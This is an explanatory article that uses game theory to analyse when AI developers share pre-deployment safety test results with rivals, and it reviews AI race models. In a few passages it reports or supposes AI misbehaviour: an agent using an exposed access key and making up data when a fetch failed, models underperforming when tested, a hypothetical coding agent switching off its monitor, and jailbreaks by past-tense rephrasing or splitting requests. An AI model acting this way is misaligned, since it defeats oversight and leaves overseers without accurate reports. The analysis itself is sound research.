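# Game-theoretic models of AI developers' incentives to share pre-deployment safety test results

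## Which safety test results can be shared, and with whom

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety before releasing them. These tests produce findings that nobody outside the company has, such as that a model can guide a user through a step in making a toxin, or that a certain phrasing gets past its refusals. The company publishes some findings on release day in a document usually called a "model card" or "system card". It shares others with a few chosen outsiders or keeps them internal. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, can help explain which findings a company shares.

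A *test result* is a finding from a safety test that a developer runs on a model before releasing it. *Sharing* means passing a test result to a rival developer, directly or through an intermediary. *Disclosure* means making a result known to anyone outside the developer, including rivals, customers, investors, governments and the public.

### What the tests look for

Some tests look for dangerous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skill that could help someone do large-scale harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped guide, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result is much less definite than a finding that the models could provide such help.

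Other tests measure the strength of safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around the models. A "red team" of people or programs then acts as the attacker and tries to get past these safeguards. A successful attack is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are very simple, and researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

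The remaining tests concern unsafe behaviour by the model itself, with no attacker involved. *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, in the business newspaper Mint, reports that OpenAI has described an agent that used an exposed access key to fetch historical data and made the data up when the retrieval failed. This happened during training rather than in a dedicated safety test, but such tests are designed to provoke this kind of behaviour.

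All of these tests are imperfect measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that some perform below their ability when tested. A red team's findings also depend on its members, how many rounds of attack it gets and what tools the model has. A test that finds a danger is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds none.

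### What there is to share

Suppose a red team writes 100 forbidden requests, splits each into innocent-looking steps, and gets a usable answer to 30 of the requests. The numbers are invented, but splitting up harmful tasks is a real attack. The developer then has three things it could share.

A developer has a safety test score of 30 out of 100 for its own model. A customer choosing between products would want to know this score. A rival can do less with it because it describes another developer's model.

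Rivals' models probably share a weakness found in one developer's model. Bengio and colleagues point to signs that separately developed models process information in similar ways, so a trick that works on one may well work on another. The trick is the part of a test result that is valuable to a rival, and also the part that does the most damage if misused. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how well safeguards hold, recommends that publishers consider whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort needed to exploit it. The answer depends partly on how severe the weakness is, how easily it transfers to other models and whether anyone can patch it. A developer might reasonably tell a few competitors about an attack without disclosing it to the public.

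The developer can also share its test method: the 100 requests, the procedure for splitting them and the rule for scoring answers. A rival can then run the test on its own model without having to take the sender's word, and the sender's score stays secret. The sender gives away the work that went into the test, and perhaps a hint about what worries it. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) made a similar point about risk models, which map how an AI system could lead to harm. They thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which are more sensitive and transfer less well.

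### Who receives it

Rival developers can act on shared test results more directly than other recipients, by fixing their own models, but they also compete with the sender for customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has had a sharing agreement since March 2025 that limits recipients to a list of safety uses. This limit suggests that members might otherwise be tempted to use the information for other purposes.

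A developer has mixed reasons to share test results with customers and investors, who cannot fix a model's flaws but do decide whether to buy the model or fund the developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on what they publish, observes that good capability scores help to sell a model, while reported risks could invite lawsuits. Only 4 of the 13 companies it graded both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release.

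Governments, unlike customers, can impose conditions on a release or warn other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a developer to inform them. It may voluntarily brief an agency on preliminary red-team findings before anything has gone wrong, or it may file a formal incident report after an event that meets a legal definition. The Forum warns that if a voluntary briefing can trigger the duty to file a formal report, companies will rationally limit what they say. The warning deserves some discount because the Forum's members have an interest in light reporting duties. But the argument does not depend on who makes it, and participants in the risk-modelling workshop also thought that developers might need legal protection before they would share concerns early.

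Outside evaluators can produce results as well as receive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under a private contract, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator may therefore learn of a bad result but have no right to disclose it.

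A developer can share different information with different audiences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports support for a tiered approach, in which broad lessons go to a wide audience and sensitive details go to trusted technical bodies.

### Why timing matters

A warning helps a rival most before that rival deploys its own model, when it can retrain the model, add a filter or delay deployment. After deployment, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a fix disrupts the businesses that have built on the model, and a single fault can appear in every application that runs on it. The problem is worse if the rival has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can copy them and the rival cannot patch the copies.

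Suppose a developer finds a weakness in March and its rival releases a model in April. Warning the rival in March could prevent harm that a warning in May could only shorten. But March may also be when the developer has the most to lose by sharing, because its own model is still unannounced and the result would reveal something about it. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a deal that would let each test the other's commercially available models. This would avoid exposing unreleased products, but any warning would come after customers had started using the model.

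### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has *players*, a set of choices for each player, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about, so a higher number is always better for that player.

Two bakeries are on the same street, one beside the railway station and the other further along. Each decides whether to open early or late. The table gives invented daily profits in hundreds of pounds, with the station bakery's profit listed first.

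| | Second opens early | Second opens late |
|---|---|---|
| **First opens early** | 6, 2 | 8, 4 |
| **First opens late** | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

The first bakery does better by opening early whether the second opens early (6 against 3) or late (8 against 5). Opening early is its *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other player does. The second bakery has no dominant strategy. It does better to open early if the first opens late (7 against 5), but if the first opens early, the commuters buy their bread at the station and the second does better to open late (4 against 2). Its owner can predict that the first bakery will open early, so she opens late. These choices form an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

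An equilibrium is a prediction of what players will do, and the predicted outcome may not be good. Suppose that each early opening brings a delivery van that wakes the neighbours, who would pay 5 to stay asleep. The equilibrium is then worth 8 + 4 − 5 = 7 to the street as a whole, while two late openings would be worth 10. The lost sleep doesn't affect either bakery's profits, so it doesn't change what either bakery does.

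The same sort of table applies if the players are two AI developers instead of two bakeries, and each chooses whether to share or withhold a test result instead of whether to open early or late. Depending on the payoffs, the game can be a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken or a stag hunt, three standard games with different equilibria.

### Private information, and what a receiver can check

Both bakers know every number in their table, but each AI developer has *private information*, which is something that one player knows and the others do not. A developer knows which safety problems came up while it was building a model and how the model did on internal tests, and outsiders mostly don't. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates the dealings between AI companies, evaluators and regulators, treats internal evaluation results as part of each company's private state. In the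 simulation, a transparency law makes part of that state public.

Much then depends on whether the receiver can check what the developer tells it. A *verifiable result* is one the receiver can check, so the sender can withhold it but cannot falsify it. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) formalizes this by letting the sender present evidence for any set of possibilities that includes the true one, or present nothing. A developer whose model failed on 30 out of 100 requests could prove "exactly 30" or "between 10 and 50", or stay silent, but it could not prove "fewer than 10".

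An unsupported claim has no such limit, because the developer can say "fewer than 10" whatever the true figure is. The receiver therefore has to consider what the developer would gain by lying. Much of the economics of disclosure does not address this problem. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a general model of disclosure by firms, assumes that whatever a firm discloses is verifiable, and combines the firm's reasons for silence into one cost that only the firm can observe.

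How well that assumption fits AI safety tests depends on the content of the result and on who receives it. A rival that hears about the splitting attack can try it on its own model the same afternoon. But nobody can confirm the score of 30 out of 100 without access to the unreleased model and to the test. Among the companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only IBM had published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

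Good safety results are also harder to prove than bad ones. A developer can prove that a model has a flaw by demonstrating a working jailbreak, but a report that a red team found nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the team didn't search hard, and a receiver who sees only the report cannot tell which. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the standard economic result that sellers generally reveal their quality voluntarily when disclosure is free and buyers can verify it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how customers fare when they know less about AI systems than suppliers do, notes that suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks.

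### The developer's gain and society's

A developer's gain from sharing a test result can differ from society's because much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither built nor bought it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related case, in which a company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it does not collect the full value of that spending. The model covers investment rather than the sharing of test results, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since a developer whose warning spares a rival's users some harm earns nothing from those users.

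Sharing can also benefit developers while harming others. A developer might gain from publishing a striking attack that shows off its red team, even though criminals could then use the attack. Competitors who exchange findings about unreleased products might also find it easier to collude to compete less aggressively. Antitrust law forbids such collusion, and the Frontier Model Forum says it designed its sharing arrangements to comply with that law.

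Few published models address which safety test results developers share, or with whom. Most game-theoretic work on AI developers is about how fast they race and how much safety they give up for speed. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two teams choose safe or unsafe development in each round and divide the market in proportion to their speed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which the unsafe choice is dominant within each round, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses all its earnings at the end.

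The race model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to addressing disclosure than most such models. Two firms each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader holds back to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be sustained. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for some time before deployment. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

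Hidden information matters in their model, but nobody in it decides what to reveal. The delay is a fixed number that hides how capable an AI system is, and the model includes no separate finding about whether the system is dangerous. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a related model by Stafford and Trager that also falls short. Developers in it do share knowledge, but only as a raw amount of information about the technology, so the model doesn't distinguish instructions for building a better system from a warning that the system helps people make toxins. Research on other kinds of disclosure, such as company reports and nutrition labels, has better-developed theory about both this distinction and the choice between disclosing and staying silent.

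## When sharing is a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt

Two developers may both withhold test results even though both would gain if both shared them. The usual explanation is that each hopes to benefit from the other's report without making its own. But they might also withhold results because each expects the other to report the same problem, or because each doubts that the other will report at all. A model with two developers and two choices is enough to distinguish these three failures, which matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

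### The sharing game

Suppose two developers have each found a safety problem while testing an unreleased model. Each decides whether to share its test result with the other, without knowing what the other will decide. The numbers in this *sharing game* are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

Sharing lowers a developer's payoff by c, which covers staff time, embarrassment if a flaw becomes public and any help the result gives a competitor. Sharing also makes models safer, which gives each developer a benefit of g1 if one of them shares and g2 if both do. The sender benefits from its own report because a disaster at its rival could turn customers and governments against the whole industry. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the sender and receiver benefit equally.

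Game theorists label the four possible payoffs R, S, T and P, for "reward", "sucker's payoff", "temptation" and "punishment".

| What happens | The developer's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both share | R = g2 − c |
| The developer alone shares | S = g1 − c |
| The developer alone withholds | T = g1 |
| Neither shares | P = 0 |

If the rival withholds, the developer gets g1 − c by sharing and 0 by withholding, so it shares only if g1 is greater than c. If the rival shares, the developer gets g2 − c by sharing and g1 by withholding, so it shares only if g2 − g1 is greater than c. In both cases, the developer ignores the rival's benefit and compares the cost of sharing with what its report would add to its own benefit, which may be more or less when the rival also shares.

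With c fixed at 3, different benefits produce five different games.

| g1, g2 | R | S | T | P | Game | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both withhold |
| 5, 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Chicken | One shares and the other withholds |
| 1, 6 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt | Both share, or both withhold |
| 5, 10 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Sharing always pays | Both share |
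| 1, 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | Withholding suits both | Both withhold |

### When exposure costs more than the sender gains

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, withholding is best whatever the other developer does, though both would be better off if both shared. This fits two developers that have found different jailbreaks, each moderately useful to know about and rather embarrassing to admit. If each shared report gives each developer a benefit of 2 but the sender loses 3 by sharing it, both withhold and get 0, though each would get 1 if both shared. The two developers together gain 4 from a report, which exceeds the loss of 3, but the sender bears the whole loss and gets only half the benefit.

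The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. Unlike the suspects, developers cooperate by sharing what they know, in this case their test results.

Trust does not help here, because even a developer that is certain its rival will share gets a payoff of 2 from withholding and only 1 from sharing. Developers will share only if the payoffs change or someone enforces an agreement to share.

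Two developers can both stay silent without being in a prisoner's dilemma. With benefits of 1 and 2, a report is worth 2 to the two developers together but costs 3, so they would agree to keep quiet even if they could sign a binding contract to share. This might be the case if the results were minor quirks that each team could fix in a day. But if each report also spared users harm worth 2, its total value would be 4, which exceeds its cost, and society would be better off if the developers shared. Helping the two companies to cooperate would not achieve this, because they already have the outcome they prefer.

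With benefits of 5 and 10, each developer has found a separate, severe flaw that affects both companies' models. Each gains more by sending its report than it loses, so both have an incentive to share. If developers withhold results like these, the reason must lie outside the model, perhaps in a cautious legal department or a mistaken estimate of the loss from sharing.

### When one report is enough

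In *chicken*, each developer wants the other to share, but would rather share alone than have nobody share. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

Two developers are in this position if they have found the same attack and it works on both companies' models. The first report is worth 5 to each developer, since it alerts the whole industry to the problem. A second report about the same attack adds only 1, perhaps by confirming the details. The game has two equilibria in which one developer shares and gets 2 while the other withholds and gets 5. Their combined payoff is then 7, compared with 6 if both shared, so a second report would leave them worse off overall. However, they have no way to settle which of them should make the first report.

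If the developers cannot settle which of them will share, a third equilibrium describes what might happen. In a *mixed equilibrium*, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the options. If the rival shares with probability p, sharing gives an average of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, and withholding gives 5p. These are equal when p = 1/2, so each developer shares with probability 1/2, and there is a 1/4 chance that neither does. Each gets 2.5 on average, compared with 3.5 if they took turns sharing.

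The probabilities of sharing a safety warning are better understood as each developer's uncertainty about the other than as random choices. A company cannot know whether its rival's safety team will win the internal argument, so it has to guess when making its own decision.

When one developer has less to lose from sharing than the other, that difference can determine which of them shares, even without an agreement. Suppose that one developer loses 3 by sharing and the other loses 6, because the second is about to raise money from investors. The second developer will withhold its results whatever the first does, since even if it alone shared, it would lose more than the 5 it would gain. If the first developer knows this, it shares.

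Developers may also be unsure whether they are playing chicken, because neither can know before sharing whether their results overlap. Suppose that a second report adds 1 if both have found the same attack and 5 if they have found different ones. If the chance of overlap is more than one half, the expected value of the second report is less than the 3 that a developer loses by sharing it. A developer that thinks overlap is more likely than not will therefore treat the game as chicken and hope that the other reports. If the results actually differ, at least one useful warning will not be sent.

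### With more developers, silence becomes likelier

Several companies build advanced models, and one warning could serve all of them. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, where one volunteer can benefit a whole group but everyone would rather somebody else did it. He connected it to what psychologists had called "diffusion of responsibility", in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the game has no dominant strategy, since a player would choose to act if they knew nobody else would.

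Suppose that each of n developers gains 5 if anyone reports, that a developer loses 3 by reporting, and that further reports add nothing. A developer that reports gets 2 for certain. One that withholds gets 5 if at least one other developer reports and 0 otherwise, so a developer is indifferent between reporting and withholding when the chance that no other developer reports is 3/5. If each developer withholds with probability q, indifference requires q^(n − 1) = 3/5. In general, q is the (n − 1)th root of the ratio of the loss from reporting to the gain from a report (Diekmann, 1993).

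| Number of developers | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 23% | 46% |
| 5 | 12% | 53% |
| 10 | 6% | 57% |

The 36% figure for two developers is higher than the 25% in the chicken example because a second report now adds nothing, so each developer has less reason to report. As the group grows, each developer becomes so much less likely to report that having more potential reporters does not make up for it. The average payoff is also poor, since each developer expects to get 2 however large the group is, exactly what it would get by reporting for certain.

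These percentages apply to the equilibrium in which all the developers use the same strategy. There are also n equilibria in which one developer reports and the rest do not, but Diekmann observes that groups cannot usually reach them without coordination. Real groups may do better than the theory predicts. Experiments have not confirmed its claim that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It* points out that many large social groups have overcome the temptation to leave the work to others. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to companies, which weigh legal advice and shareholders' interests as well as a sense of duty.

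One possible fix is to invite all the developers to offer a report, then require only one of the volunteers to provide it. This reduces the expected burden of volunteering, but *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance of nobody volunteering still rises with the size of the group. Naming the reporter in advance avoids this problem because no developer has to guess what the others will do.

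Developers that can see whether a rival has reported face a waiting game instead. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses a version in which each player decides how long to wait for someone else to act, while delay hurts everyone. Suppose that a warning is worth 5 to each of two developers today, that its value falls by 0.5 a week as a release date approaches, and that a developer loses 3 by sending it. Each developer loses 0.5 by waiting a week, but avoids the loss of 3 if its rival reports first. If both follow the same strategy, each has roughly a 15% chance of reporting in any given week. After four weeks the warning is worth only 3, so neither has a reason to send it. There is about a one in four chance that neither will have reported by then.

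### When reports are useful only in combination

In a *stag hunt*, each developer wants to share if the other will, and to withhold if the other will not. The name comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone (retold in an opinion piece on AI competition, Fortune 2026).

Sharing is a stag hunt when results mean little separately but a lot together. Suppose one developer's model scores oddly low on chemistry tests and another's scores oddly low on hacking tests. Each result looks like a glitch on its own, but together they suggest that a training method both companies use is teaching models to hide what they can do. Say one shared report is worth 1 to each developer, both reports together are worth 6 to each, and a developer loses 3 by sharing. If both share, each gets 3, which beats the 1 that either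 would get by holding back while the other shared. But a developer that shares alone gets −2, so it should share only if it expects the other to.

If a developer thinks the other will share with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, from sharing and p from withholding. Sharing is therefore better when p is above 1/2. If each developer puts the other's chance of sharing at 40%, both may withhold even though both would prefer that they both share.

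Whether sharing test results is a stag hunt depends on how much each report adds to the other. Fortune instead describes a stag hunt as a situation in which people can use a resource without using it up but can also exclude others from it, and concludes that AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Test results have both properties, since a company can keep a finding secret and a second company can use it without depriving the first. But they have these properties in all five versions of the sharing game, and only one version is a stag hunt.

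### What trust can and cannot do

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the general rule that a company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating exceeds its expected payoff from not cooperating, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. The paper, written at OpenAI, is about how much companies invest in developing AI responsibly rather than what they tell each other, but the rule applies equally well to sharing.

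They derive five conditions that favour cooperation: companies trust each other, gain a lot if both cooperate, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting the other's cooperation, and suffer badly if neither cooperates. A company that visibly comes to trust its rival also gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and a visible loss of trust can spread in the same way.

In a footnote they add an exception for "anti-coordination games", in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Chicken is one of these. The sharing game shows why the exception matters. The expected value to a developer of its own report is:

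- 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the value of p
- 5 − 4p in chicken
- 1 + 4p in the stag hunt

A developer gains by sharing when this value exceeds the cost of 3, which happens when p is above 1/2 in the stag hunt and below 1/2 in chicken. Suppose an industry meeting persuades each developer that its rival is 70% likely to share. Developers with complementary results will share them, while developers with duplicate results will withhold theirs, each expecting the other to share. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma will still withhold their results.

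Askell and colleagues also argue that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change that solves the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. If the cost of sharing falls from 3 to 2.5, for example, a developer in the stag hunt needs to be only 37.5% confident that its rival will share, down from 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developers still withhold their results, because sending a report costs 2.5 and brings the sender only 2.

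Their analysis has limits that also apply to the sharing game. Cooperation comes in degrees, and a company may not be able to tell whether another is keeping to an agreement. A developer might reveal that an attack exists but leave out the detail that makes it work, and its rival could find it hard to say whether this counts as sharing.

### The dispute about the race

Public debate about which game AI developers are playing has mostly been about speed. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but in formal models, whether it is one depends on the conditions.

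*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first country to build the AI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost h from the added danger.

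A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). It also suffers harm h from the danger. If the gain is larger than the harm, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is larger, both countries staying at the baseline pace is also an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the expected gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the harm to each country is 1, and a stag hunt if it is 3. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer h anyway and holding back would only lower its chance of winning.

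Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a larger prize brings a larger danger. People who favour racing assume that the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, could overpower any other state. An AI that powerful would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, give rivals a reason to attack before the project was finished, and put enormous power in the hands of whoever ran it. Anyone who believes in a large A should therefore also believe in a large h, which makes the race a stag hunt, or what Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma".

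They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), where p is the chance that the other state holds back, so a state needs to be only a little over 11% confident that its rival will hold back. These payoffs are also illustrative, so the 11% is not an estimate, but the example supports their more general claim that states can rely on imperfect ways of checking up on each other if a race is bad enough compared with mutual restraint.

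Hunter Ash, whom *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) quotes at length, takes the opposing view that restraint makes sense only if the danger is extremely likely. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked, whereas a country that falls behind on advanced AI may have no chance to respond. Ash concludes that the logic of deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well over 50%.

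In reply, the essay calculates when building is worse than pausing if the rival pauses. Let W be the gain from winning, D the size of the catastrophic loss and P(doom) the probability that the winner's AI causes the catastrophe. A player that also pauses gets 0, while a player that builds gains W with probability 1 − P(doom) and loses D with probability P(doom). Building is therefore worse if P(doom) exceeds W/(W + D), which turns the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If D equals W, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if D is 9 times W and to 1% if D is 99 times W. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a player whose rival has paused cannot lose the race.

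The algebra in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* is sound on its assumptions, so any disagreement must be about the numbers and whether both sides accept them. One reader objects in the comments that W may be very large for an individual leader, who might expect advanced AI to let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Leaders may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that both sides think catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning is good, but one puts its probability at 5% and the other at 30%. The first side will build whatever the other does. The second, if it expects this, will build too. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if both sides see the game as a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that the two countries assess the risks identically, and they note that differing perceptions could change their results.

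Other models add differences between the racers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country starts ahead. There are four possible outcomes, depending on the cost of catastrophe, the size of the lead and the advantage of winning. Both countries may pause voluntarily, both may race, or they may be in a stag hunt. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it can probably win even while being careful, and the laggard races because it sees racing as its only chance to win. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the people who wrote it are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

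*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also finds that a dilemma arises only under some conditions. It simulates a population of developers that copy whichever approach is doing best. When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize is close, the dilemma arises if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, developers tend to choose unsafe development even though safe development would be better for the group. Above that range, they choose safety without intervention. Below it, unsafe development is better for the group, so a rule against it would reduce welfare.

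The argument continues in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which starts again from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each sabotages the other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

### Why a verdict on racing does not settle sharing

How fast to develop AI and whether to share test results are separate choices. Two developers could race at full speed and still warn each other about severe flaws, or agree to slow down and still withhold embarrassing results. Askell and colleagues similarly note that companies can stop competing over how little they spend on safety while continuing to compete in research.

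Sharing also has a different payoff structure from racing. In the race models of Abraham and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a player that expects its rival to race does best to race too, because restraint by one side achieves too little. But a warning can be worth sending even if the rival never sends anything back. Chicken therefore naturally describes some sharing problems but not the race. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken in an appendix and call it generally unrealistic for the race they study, since it would require the slower country to be more likely to finish first.

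A developer decides only once, or at least slowly, whether to race, but it decides whether to share each new result separately. In the same month, two companies might find the same jailbreak, hold complementary findings about deceptive behaviour, and each discover a minor fault that neither cares about. Sharing is a different game in each case. To claim that AI companies are generally in a prisoner's dilemma over test results, one would need to show that most results have payoffs like those in the first row of the table of five games. The race models contain no evidence on this.

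The race does affect sharing indirectly, by changing the costs and benefits. Suppose that fiercer competition raises the cost of sharing from 3 to 6 because a rival can use the result to catch up. The game with benefits of 5 and 10, where sharing was always the better choice, then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Sending a report brings a developer a benefit of 5 at a cost of 6, so neither shares, even though each would gain 4 if both did.

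Unlike countries, companies can also sign contracts that a court will enforce, and governments can impose rules on them. A prisoner's dilemma between two companies in the same country may therefore be easier to escape than one between two rival states.

### Matching the remedy to the game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 for withholding would make sharing the better choice whatever the rival did. Cutting the cost of sharing from 3 to below 2 would do the same, for example through legal protection for companies that report. Repeated dealings can also encourage sharing if each developer makes its future reports conditional on the other's. Enforcement is difficult because a developer that withholds a result can claim that it found nothing.

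Chicken needs less enforcement, because it is enough for both developers to know whose turn it is to report. That developer prefers the 2 it gets by reporting to the 0 it would get if neither reported, and the other is content to wait. A penalty for withholding could be wasteful, since it might push both into reporting the same thing. Assigning a reporter would not solve the other two games, because the assigned developer would lose 1 by reporting alone in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

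In a stag hunt, each developer needs good evidence that the other will share. Katzke and Futerman distinguish between commitment, which changes a player's payoffs, and verification, which lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Verification can be enough in a stag hunt because neither side wants to be the only one withholding. But in discussing arms control, they note that an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other's secrets. Similarly, a developer might have to look inside its rival's unreleased model to confirm that the rival had shared everything. An intermediary that held both developers' results and released them together would require less access and still reduce the risk of one developer sharing alone.

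| Game | Why developers fail to share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A report costs its sender more than the sender gains, whatever the other developer does | Change the payoffs, or enforce an agreement to share |
| Chicken, or the volunteer's dilemma with more than two developers | One report is enough, and each developer waits for another to make it | Assign a reporter in advance, and rotate the job |
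| Stag hunt | Reports are useful only together, and each developer doubts that the other will share | Provide assurance that the other will share, for example by releasing both results at once |

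## What a rival gains from another developer's test result

In the sharing game, a developer lost 3 by sharing a result, which combined staff time, embarrassment and help for a rival. The help is the hardest part to estimate because it depends on what the rival does with the result. We assume for now that the result is true and the rival believes it, although a rival may doubt a warning that would slow it down.

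### What the rival can do

Say a developer is testing a coding agent, a model that works on software for hours without supervision, and finds that the agent sometimes switches off the program that monitors it. The developer traces the fault to a new training method, drops the method and postpones the launch by three months. If it tells a rival all of this, the rival can respond in several ways.

| Rival's response | How it can help the sender | How it can hurt the sender |
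|---|---|---|
| Fixes the same flaw | An accident at the rival becomes less likely | The rival skips the work of finding the flaw and may launch sooner |
| Abandons the training method | No unsafe agent built this way reaches the market | The rival stops wasting time and moves to the methods that the sender now uses |
| Learns that such an agent is possible | A rival that is far behind may give up | A rival that is close may spend more to get there first |
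| Learns that the sender is delayed | The rival may feel less hurried and test for longer | The rival may rush to launch during the delay |

A test result can reveal a flaw in an AI agent and how to fix it, which matters for safety. It can also reveal the agent's abilities and launch date, which mostly help a rival judge where it stands in the race. A developer can try to share only the safety information by sending the test and the fix without naming the model or the launch date, though a well-informed rival might guess both.

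### What sharing costs, and when it pays

Suppose the first company to launch a reliable agent wins contracts worth 100. If the sender withholds the flaw, its chance of winning stays at 0.7. If it shares the flaw, the rival saves several months and the sender's chance falls to 0.5. Sharing therefore reduces the sender's expected winnings from 70 to 50.

As in the sharing game, an accident at the rival would also hurt the sender. If the accident would lower the sender's payoff by 400, each percentage point off its probability is worth 4 to the sender. Sharing otherwise lowers the sender's payoff by 20, so the sender gains only if sharing cuts the accident probability by more than 5 percentage points. A cut from 8% to 1% is worth 28, a net gain of 8, while a cut from 8% to 5% is worth 12, a net loss of 8.

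In general, a developer gains by sharing if

Sharing a test result benefits the sender if its loss from an accident, multiplied by the reduction in the accident's probability, is greater than the value of the prize multiplied by the fall in the sender's chance of winning.

The left side is g1 in the sharing game, the benefit a developer gets from its own report when the other developer does not report. The right side is the competitive part of c.

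The rival gains the 20 that the sender loses, so its expected winnings rise from 30 to 50. The two companies' combined expected winnings stay the same, so any overall cut in the accident probability makes them better off together. But the sender will withhold every result that cuts that probability by less than 5 percentage points.

The threshold also depends on how much the sender can lose. A start-up worth 150 cannot lose more than 150 in an accident, so it needs a cut of over 13 points for sharing to be worthwhile. A company that would lose 2,000 needs a cut of only 1 point. If the prize is the same for both, the larger company has more reason to share.

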